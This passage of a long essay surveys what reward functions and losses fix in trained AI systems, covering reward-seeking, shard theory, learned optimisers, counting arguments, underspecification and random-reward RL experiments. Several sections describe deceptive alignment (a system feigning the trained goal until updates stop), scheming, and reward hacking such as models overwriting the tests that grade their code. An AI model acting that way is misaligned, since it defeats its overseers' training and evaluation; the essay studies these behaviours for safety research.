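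A more substantial objection concerns agents that keep learning while in use. It relies on a distinction between two things people call goals. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at, such as a clean floor. A success metric is the quantity the agent uses to judge whether a state is worth aiming at. For a person, eating an ice cream could be a target state, and the value their brain signals when they eat it could be the success metric. On this account, Turner is right that reward usually isn't a target state, but agents still optimise for it as a success metric.

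The argument is that a continual learner needs a common scale for comparing outcomes. To decide whether an unfamiliar corridor is worth exploring, a robot has to compare the points it gives up while exploring with the points it might gain later. Many neuroscientists think animal brains use a common currency of value in roughly this way.

An agent can explore without a measure of success, but this argument establishes that it needs one to explore *well*. Sutton and Barto's second learner explored by picking at random 10% of the time, and REINFORCE explores by sampling its actions. The argument also doesn't apply to most language models as they are used today, because they stop learning before release. It would matter more for the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build, which would learn from experience throughout their lives.

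### Shard theory

If training doesn't install the reward function as a goal, it presumably installs something else, and Turner and Pope propose shard theory to describe it. A shard is a group of computations that similar rewards have strengthened and that become active in similar situations. The office robot might have one shard that activates near wrappers and another that activates when its battery is low, and its behaviour would depend on which were active and how strongly. Such an agent has several context-dependent values and no single goal. Turner thought a shard for reward was possible but expected it to be weak compared with the rest. He admits that people are awkward evidence for this, because he thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. Shard theory fits the way rewards strengthen particular habits, but it is informal,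 and it is easy to explain almost any behaviour afterwards by naming a shard that must have been active. Turner has since become less attached to predicting which shards will form, because he now expects the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, and doubts that the networks themselves will be agents in the relevant sense.

### What pretraining changes

Turner gave another argument for his prediction in 2022. He argued that reward-seeking probably has to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main aim, but that the system has no concept of reward at that stage, so there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He said that asking why a young agent wouldn't think "putting this away will lead to reward" is like asking why it wouldn't think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue".

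He was picturing a robot that learns from scratch, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, including textbooks and arguments about reward-seeking AI, before it receives its first reward. He did note in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed pretrained models. By 2025 he had withdrawn the argument and accepted that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward.

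In the three-weight example, "reward expected" can now be active from the start. After the first reward, its weight rises to 0.5, the same as the others. This refutes the claim that reward-directed thoughts can't get started, but it doesn't make them dominant.

Training on many tasks could make expected reward a stronger influence on behaviour than task-specific features, a possibility Turner raised in 2022. Suppose a model trains on ten tasks, each with its own feature, and "reward expected" is active in all of them. The model takes the rewarded action once in each task, with the same update as before. The task weights end up between 0.10 and 0.50, while the weight on expected reward reaches about 2.26 because it is updated in all ten tasks. But a feature for following the user's instructions would also be active in every task and would grow just as fast, so the example favours general features,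 of which expected reward is only one.

Turner gives two further reasons for taking reward-seeking more seriously than he used to. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of clever AI systems that seek reward, and a model that identifies itself as a clever AI system may imitate them. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

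The concession doesn't affect his point about definitions, since what a model has read can't make reward its goal by definition. It also doesn't undermine his claim that reward functions don't represent goals. Pretraining arguably supports that claim, because the same reward for the same action strengthens different things in a model that was thinking about its grader and in a model that wasn't. Reward shaping is further evidence for it. Engineers often give a robot extra points for moving towards the bin to help it learn, even though they don't want it to stay near the bin.

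The claim that reward reinforces behaviour and states no goal is convincing as an account of how rewards change large networks, but it is too broad as a general statement about what reward functions are. An engineer can choose a reward function because it describes what they want, and under the conditions of the convergence theorems, that function determines the behaviour.

The prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal has lost the most support. Without the argument from early ignorance, it rests on the competition between reward and everything that accompanies it, and we can't predict by reasoning alone how that competition will turn out in a given model. Researchers can measure it, though, and OpenAI has tested how far a trained model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

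## The view that many different goals fit the same objective

Turner's account explains how reward changes a network, but it doesn't predict what the finished network will pursue. On a third view, this is because the training objective acts as a filter. It removes networks that score badly, but may leave several that score equally well and have different goals. For example, the office robot was trained with every bin beside a door, so something other than the reward has to determine whether it heads for bins or doors.

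### Learned optimisers and their objectives

The terms usually used to discuss this view come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the longer paper that Mikulik's essay introduced. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that rate highly on an objective it contains. This definition is stricter than the one Sutton borrowed from Dennett, because it excludes a chess program that has simply memorised a good reply to every position.

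The training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may be another, for example if the robot plans its own route to the bin. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its goal a mesa-objective, in contrast to the base objective used in training. "Learned optimiser" and "learned objective" are plainer names. If θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, the two searches are:

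θ = the weights with the highest expected O_train(π_θ)

π_θ = the policy with the highest expected O_learned(π)

The second line assumes that the network plans perfectly, which no real network does. Engineers write only O_train. O_learned doesn't appear in the first line and affects the score only through the policy, so two networks with different learned objectives score the same if they act the same in training.

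Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, so somebody studying the records could work out that it is for light and not for pressing. But training adjusts the agents according to what they do, which is the same for both, so it doesn't favour either goal.

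Hubinger and colleagues use this framework to separate two problems. Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the engineers want, and it fails when the bin sensor rewards staplers. Inner alignment means getting the learned objective to match the training objective. If the sensor works perfectly and the robot still heads for doors, inner alignment has failed. A better sensor would fix only the first problem. The distinction is less useful for a network that doesn't contain an objective. If the robot is a bundle of habits, as shard theory suggests, there may be no definite objective to compare with the reward.

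### What selects among the goals that fit

A cleaning robot could do equally well in training whether it wants clean floors, wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, or wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. Once in use, a robot that wants dust might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant, and one that wants to sweep might tip its dust back on the floor and start again. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training doesn't distinguish between such goals, most of the goals that fit will be wrong.

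They also expect training to favour simpler goals. "Go to the door" probably takes less of a network to represent than "put unwanted things in the bin", which requires some idea of what people want to keep. Because so many wrong goals fit the objective, several are likely to be simpler than the right one. A simple substitute goal can also reduce the planning needed, because a robot that values full bins for their own sake doesn't need to work out why anyone wants them full.

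The order of learning may also favour substitutes. Gradient methods improve each weight given the current state of the others, so an ability that helps on its own tends to develop before one that helps only in combination. A robot that can't yet reach a door gains nothing from knowing that doors matter because bins stand beside them. It would become good at reaching doors first, and might learn about bins later. But if reaching doors already earns full reward, there is little pressure to learn anything else.

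Engineers can rule out some unintended goals by varying the training, for example by putting the bin under the window in some offices. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. If a goal takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and at 30 bits there are about a billion. But one new situation can rule out many wrong goals at once. If each situation eliminated half of those remaining, 20 situations would be enough to rule out about a million. It is harder to find situations that distinguish between goals nobody has thought of.

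### Deceptive alignment

More varied training helps only if a wrong goal eventually leads to wrong behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where it doesn't. A robot will make five trips across a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but the robot wants to go to corner B as often as it can. The engineers update it after each of the first two trips and then stop. If it goes to B during training, the update changes its goal to A.

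A robot that goes straight to B gets there once, because after the update it goes to A every time. A robot that goes to A twice and then to B three times does better by its own standard. It gets a perfect score in training precisely because it wants something else. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they give three conditions for it:

- The system's goal extends beyond the next update, so it matters to the system what later versions of itself do.
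- The system knows that training is selecting it for something, and has some idea what.
- It expects the threat of being changed to go away eventually.

The grid example assumes all of these. The second is fairly plausible for a language model, given what its pretraining text contains. The first is more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues thought such a goal would most plausibly arise if the training tasks required planning across episodes, but much language-model training scores each task separately.

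If the conditions do hold, further training may not correct the system's goal, because the goal no longer affects what the system does in training. The updates may instead improve the system's understanding of what the engineers reward. A deceptive system differs from one that seeks reward for its own sake, because it would stop trying to score well once it thought scores no longer mattered.

### Counting goals

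Deceptive alignment makes the number of candidate goals look enormous, since almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well in training. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes how people argue from such numbers. If there are many more Xs than Ys, they say, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers an argument of this kind about "schemers", roughly the deceptive systems just described. The argument is that a schemer can score well with a very wide range of goals, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

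Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers using 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost all of the functions that fit the 992 examples give mostly wrong answers elsewhere, and one picked at random would get about 0.005% of the remaining problems right. But real networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

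Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these classifiers were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training avoids such bad solutions even when they are nearby and far more numerous than good ones.

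Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to counting arguments because training doesn't choose networks at random. Gyges compares them to the creationist argument that nature couldn't have found working proteins at random, since hardly any of the possible proteins work. That argument fails because evolution doesn't choose proteins at random either.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger defends a version of the argument that counts settings of the weights instead of functions or goals. Simple functions leave more of the weights free, so more settings produce them. For example, a network with ten weights, each either 0 or 1, has 1,024 settings. A simple rule that fixes three weights leaves seven free, so 128 settings implement it. A complicated rule that fixes eight weights has only four settings. If one simple rule and 20 complicated ones fit the training data, the simple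 rule has 128 settings and the complicated ones have 80 in total. With 100 complicated rules, the total would be 400, and training would probably produce one of them instead of the simple rule.

Hubinger's version is consistent with networks learning to add, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But its conclusion depends on which goals are simple for a neural network, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a large one. Another commenter reasonably asks why counting goals still matters once they are weighted by simplicity. The usual answer is that the simplest goal that fits the objective needn't be the one we want. Training can still produce the right goal, though. One game-playing agent ran to the right instead of collecting a coin, and researchers corrected this by moving the coin in a few per cent of its training levels.

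Belrose and Pope argue that neural networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it sees a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. One defender of the counting argument replies that discussing an AI system that can plan and deceive already assumes that training overcame this obstacle. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. He also concedes that the counting argument gives negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

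Carlsmith's argument fails if it treats every goal as equally likely. However, networks' success on new data isn't strong evidence against schemers, because a schemer would do well on new data too. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems much too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely, and they give only a few lines of positive evidence about what networks favour.

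They also object that counting goals treats a goal as a separate part of the system. A hospital planning system could ask a language model for many plans for an operation, score each for its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the one with the lowest risk. It searches and has an explicit objective, so it is an optimiser by Hubinger's definition. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would be very unlikely to pick one that blackmails the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because the scorer learned from ordinary hospital plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an exceptionally good score. So even if we find an objective inside a system, we may not be able to predict its behaviour by imagining a clever person with that aim.

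### The comparison with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI systems trained by anything like current methods would end up with preferences very different from ours, and that powerful enough systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. According to the book's website, a system might aim at something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a comparison to evolution.

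Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. It produced people who like tasty food and sex, both of which used to go along with having surviving children. People then invented contraception and used it to have sex without reproducing. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, claims that humanity has accepted this kind of bargain whenever technology has made it possible. Turner uses the same facts to argue that trained systems needn't aim at reward. Yudkowsky and Soares take them to suggest that trained systems may not aim at anything their designers chose.

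Hubinger and colleagues explain why natural selection might favour people who care about food and pain over people who care about passing on their genes. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

Critics dispute how badly the human case turned out. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want a future full of people like themselves, so they are at least somewhat aligned with passing on their genes. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* takes the other side, with a thought experiment in which somebody offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Few people would accept. Both observations seem right, and together they suggest that people's goals partly match the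 goal of passing on their genes, and that this match worked well until the environment changed.

Another objection is that evolution selects genomes, while training directly adjusts the network that acts. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), argues that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's structure and its reward function, and that a person's particular goals then develop during their lifetime. If so, people who use contraception may be quite faithfully pursuing what their brains reward, and the mismatch is between that reward and genetic fitness. Contraception would then look more like a failure of outer alignment than of inner alignment.

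In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman gives a reason to keep the comparison between evolution and gradient descent. Under certain assumptions, evolution on average changes each trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest, as a gradient method would. The genome then corresponds to the network's weights, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to what a language model picks up from its prompt.

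Evolution and training can move in the same direction, but they don't have the same control over the result. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to set each of the brain's trillions of connections, whereas training can adjust every weight in a network. Early humans also had no way to learn about genes, while a language model can read about its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues called their own use of evolution an "evocative analogy" and didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution does show that selecting for results can produce capable agents that want something else, but we can't use it to estimate how often this will happen in AI training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for resting their case on this analogy instead of on evidence.

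### Equal scores and different behaviour

Experiments on trained models provide more direct evidence that an objective can leave important behaviour unspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The classifiers averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs was a weak predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

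The researchers found something similar in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and finetuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 models correlated well with human judgements, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But some models relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. Given "a doctor is walking", for example, a model might rate "a man is walking" as more similar than "a woman is walking". The correlation between this bias and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Part of this difference came from the pretraining seed and remained after finetuning on the same data.

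D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures in which the training data positively reward the wrong solution. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, and ignoring them would probably have lowered its test score. By contrast, a BERT model could avoid the stereotypes and score just as well, but the test gave no reason to prefer it. These experiments measured errors and biases, and none of the models had a goal in Hubinger's sense. The results support the idea of a filter much better than they support any prediction about deceptive agents.

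Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then moved apart. Larger models later grew more alike again, but smaller ones never did. The seed may therefore matter less in larger models, at least for ordinary text. However, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that after identical safety training, the harmful requests a model refused depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

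Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that begin to misbehave on a broad range of questions after finetuning on a narrow set of examples. If many solutions fit those examples equally well, a different learning schedule might find one that behaves better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules and found no strong run with similar or lower training loss and clearly better broad behaviour. Such a solution may still exist, but it wasn't easy to reach from where the models started. The models' internal activity on the test questions before finetuning helped to predict how badly they would answer those questions afterwards, which suggests that what a model has already learned influences which solution finetuning reaches.

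## The view that training sets off abilities the model already has

By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model can already write Python, solve some equations and imitate a polite librarian or a con man. On the fourth view, later training mostly makes some of these behaviours more common and others rarer, so the objective triggers behaviours whose details come from pretraining.

Some people apply this view to character, such as whether a model is honest, and others to ability, such as whether it can solve an equation. The evidence is quite different in each case, and the view could be right about one and wrong about the other.

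### Characters in the training text

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes the best-known case for the view about character. To predict the next word of a letter from an angry landlord, a model has to work out roughly what an angry landlord would write. Over trillions of tokens, it learns to do this for many kinds of authors. janus calls the resulting network a simulator and distinguishes it from the characters it simulates. The loss rewards accurate prediction of the landlord and his tenant equally, so it gives the network neither person's goals. The goals a pretrained model appears to have depend on the character it is currently writing.

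On this account, finetuning and reinforcement learning select a character the model can already produce, which might take very little training. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the replies in a chat coming from a careful assistant. The developers then train it on example conversations, each of which is five times as likely if the careful assistant is writing the replies as if somebody else is. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by five, so three examples raise them from 1:49 to about 2.6:1, or 72%. Finetuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows why a few examples could be enough to select a character, even if they are far too few to build one.

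The account also implies that training a model on one narrow behaviour will bring out the rest of the character's behaviour. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models misbehaved broadly after finetuning on narrow examples. But, as with shards, it is easy to name a suitable character after seeing the result. A better test is to change what a model has read about a character and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

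### Documents about reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and reported it in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude to write two sets of documents in the style of pretraining text. The documents discussed reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, but didn't demonstrate it. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks, while in the other set Claude never does.

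The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, using next-token prediction. Before the models had received any reward, the researchers gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. But one large model didn't cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, and the smallest didn't cheat less after training on the documents about honesty.

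More realistic later training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but the influence could last in a less visible form. In another experiment, the researchers gave models ordinary helpfulness training, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. They then put the models in a toy environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, whatever they had read, but those that had earlier read about a cheating Claude showed substantially more reward-seeking. The rewards in the toy environment seem to have made the models cheat, while the earlier reading affected how much they sought reward.

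Hu and colleagues call this work preliminary. They used up to 150 million tokens of specially written documents, and ordinary pretraining text probably has a weaker effect.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

The main test of the view that training sets off existing abilities comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with a series of worse ones. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

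| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, although they contained no information about mathematics. By contrast, Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for incorrect answers. The OLMo models did improve when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

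Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers with Python to 90% or more. Problems on which the model switched from prose to Python accounted for 58.3% of its improvement, averaged over the different rewards.

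The researchers also produced much of the improvement without training. When they made every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same work, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. If changing the prompt can improve results this much, the model must already have had the ability.

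A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote Python even more often but was less accurate when it did than when it didn't. When the researchers rewarded common wrong answers, the mathematics model wrote more Python and Qwen2.5-7B wrote less, so each moved towards the method that already worked better for it.

### How noise can move a model

The algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline. A response's advantage, which determines whether it becomes more or less likely, is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a coin toss decides the rewards, the advantages average zero, even for the many responses that are correct, because a correct response is as likely to get a low reward as a high one.

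Shao and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. If A is the advantage, GRPO tries to increase the smaller of these two quantities:

r × A and clip(r) × A

Here clip(r) equals r between 0.8 and 1.2, and stays at the nearest limit outside that range. Suppose A is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average effect then depends on r:

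- Between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel.
- Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push, so on average the token becomes less likely.
- Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push, so on average the token becomes more likely.

This would tend to return every token to roughly its old probability, except that probabilities can't exceed 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. It would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, so clipping can push it up but never down. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that were already very likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

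*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. When they trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They estimated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

They do find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses. A low-entropy model gives much the same answer each time. This helps if the answer is usually right, but on harder problems the model can settle on a wrong one. Chen and colleagues saw improvements both when entropy rose and when it fell, so lower entropy can't be the whole explanation either.

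Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in their revised paper of February 2026, so the disagreement remains. Some of it may be due to chance, since both teams found large differences between runs. A push that averages zero over many runs can still change the model a lot in a single run, because the updates depend on which actions the model happens to draw, as they did for the two-action robot.

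### Memorised problems and stronger models

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems. On a newer test, released in May 2025, it completed none of the problems exactly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to be involved in the switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

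To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. When the researchers reversed the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance quickly collapsed.

The original experiments show a similar pattern. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which were too recent to be in Qwen's pretraining data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

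Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better without the standard chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Most of its apparent improvement from reinforcement learning was a rise to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of the baselines in several papers, including this one. They argue that researchers who claim improved reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model with better prompting.

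Memorised answers don't explain everything. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen could still solve familiar problems with different numbers in them. Chen and colleagues also got improvements from random rewards in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's output. That model had probably inherited some MATH-500 contamination too, but a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model improved less, which suggests that contamination alone wasn't enough.

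Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of 16 responses are correct, then on their measure random rewards lose an average of n × (16 − n) / 16 of the push towards correct answers. This loss is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. But it equals the whole push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push from random rewards is zero for every model. The loss is also 1.75 for a weak model with only two correct responses. The formula may help to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

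### The same answers and the same coin tosses

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a model's answers from the rest of what it has learned. The experiment used two saved versions of an OLMo model. The earlier version had finished general pretraining on about 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had been trained on 5 billion more, from a selected mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. Each version wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both versions on both sets of answers, with identical rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

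| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Final accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version improved more on average with either set of answers. Both versions trained on the same answers, so the difference can't be due to the later version being rewarded for more correct ones. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain it either. Something in the later version made it respond more to the same updates.

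The best runs overstate the effect, because picking the best of the 16 requires the correct answers, which the random rewards left out. The averages don't have this problem, and they are much smaller. The effect is also unstable. When Mao and colleagues tested twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three of them.

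The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random questions contained no arithmetic, so the model could hardly have learned arithmetic from them. The instruction probably brought out the style of worked solutions, and training happened to strengthen that style in some runs.

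### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Shao and colleagues, like several other researchers, hypothesize that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings out reasoning abilities the model already has and doesn't teach new ones, at least at the scale of open research. They take their results as support for this hypothesis. Reinforcement learning can teach new abilities in other settings. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play Go from self-play without seeing any human games. The dispute is about whether it also does so when training starts from a language model.

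Correct rewards have effects that random rewards don't. In Mao and colleagues' main experiment, the earlier OLMo version gained an average of 79.5 points when they rewarded correct answers and 4.3 when they rewarded answers at random. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards increased the use of Python at first, but the model later wrote less of it as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to answers containing Python, correct rewards still worked, but the reward for boxed answers stopped helping.

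Wu and colleagues compared the trained Qwen model with the best of 16 attempts by the original on each new arithmetic problem. The model trained with correct rewards did better. That is good evidence of real improvement, but it doesn't prove that the original never produced such answers. If a model has a 2.5% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, it will solve about a third of them at least once in 16 attempts, and about 80% in 64. Training could then raise its accuracy from 2.5% to 80% just by making it produce those rare correct answers more often.

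It is also unclear what should count as a new ability. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 90% of the time will complete only 35% of ten-step calculations. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will complete 90% of them. The model could already do every step before the training, but couldn't reliably complete the whole calculation. Wu and colleagues think something like this happened in their experiment, and that Qwen's accuracy on single steps carried over to longer problems.

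Repeated updates can also lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never produce. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The original model makes both only once in a million attempts. But if the first move earns some reward by itself, training can make it common, and the full solution then appears about once in a thousand attempts. This depends on the reward giving partial credit. Wu and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward was too rarely positive for stable training on their arithmetic problems, so they gave higher rewards to closer answers.

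A reward can also be unreliable and still teach a model a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such rewards. In one, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. It learned nothing when they reversed 50%, which makes the reward equivalent to a coin toss. The slight bias towards correct answers that remained at 40% therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. The result at 50% also shows that coin-toss rewards don't improve every Qwen model.

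### How far "trigger" is the right word

The opening section proposed changing the objective while keeping everything else the same, and then keeping the objective the same while changing other things. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaves much as a trigger account predicts. It improved greatly whether training rewarded correct answers, common wrong answers or answers chosen at random, while the same random rewards did little for most other models. Most of the ability behind Qwen's improvement came from pretraining.

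On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model, random rewards had no reliable effect, and reversed rewards ruined its performance. The result followed the objective, so "trigger" describes it poorly. The objective can also specify quite precisely a habit that the model already shows sometimes. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", more than 99% of its answers contained Python after 20 training steps. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing that word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable checker.

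Even with correct rewards, the result of training depends on the starting model. An OLMo version pretrained on only 34 billion tokens gained an average of 0.4 points from them. Mao and colleagues also found two versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy. With the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. These models needed both suitable pretraining and an informative reward, so crediting the result to either one alone would be misleading.

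The trigger account is plausible for character, but the evidence is thinner. The document experiment shows that training a model on documents about a behaviour can make that behaviour somewhat more common before the model receives any reward. It also shows that later training can suppress most of the change, and that rewarding cheating can increase it regardless of which documents the model was trained on.

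## What a reward function or loss fixes in mathematical terms

The results with random and reversed rewards depended on a few algorithms, a few starting models and a fair amount of luck. Suppose instead that training always found a policy with the highest possible score, which real training often fails to do. If the formula still left something open, something else would have to determine it, however good learning algorithms became.

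### Optimal policies on a small grid

The usual setting for this question is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s
- the probability of starting in each state
- a reward function R(s, a, s′)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, and on nothing that happened earlier. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

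G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

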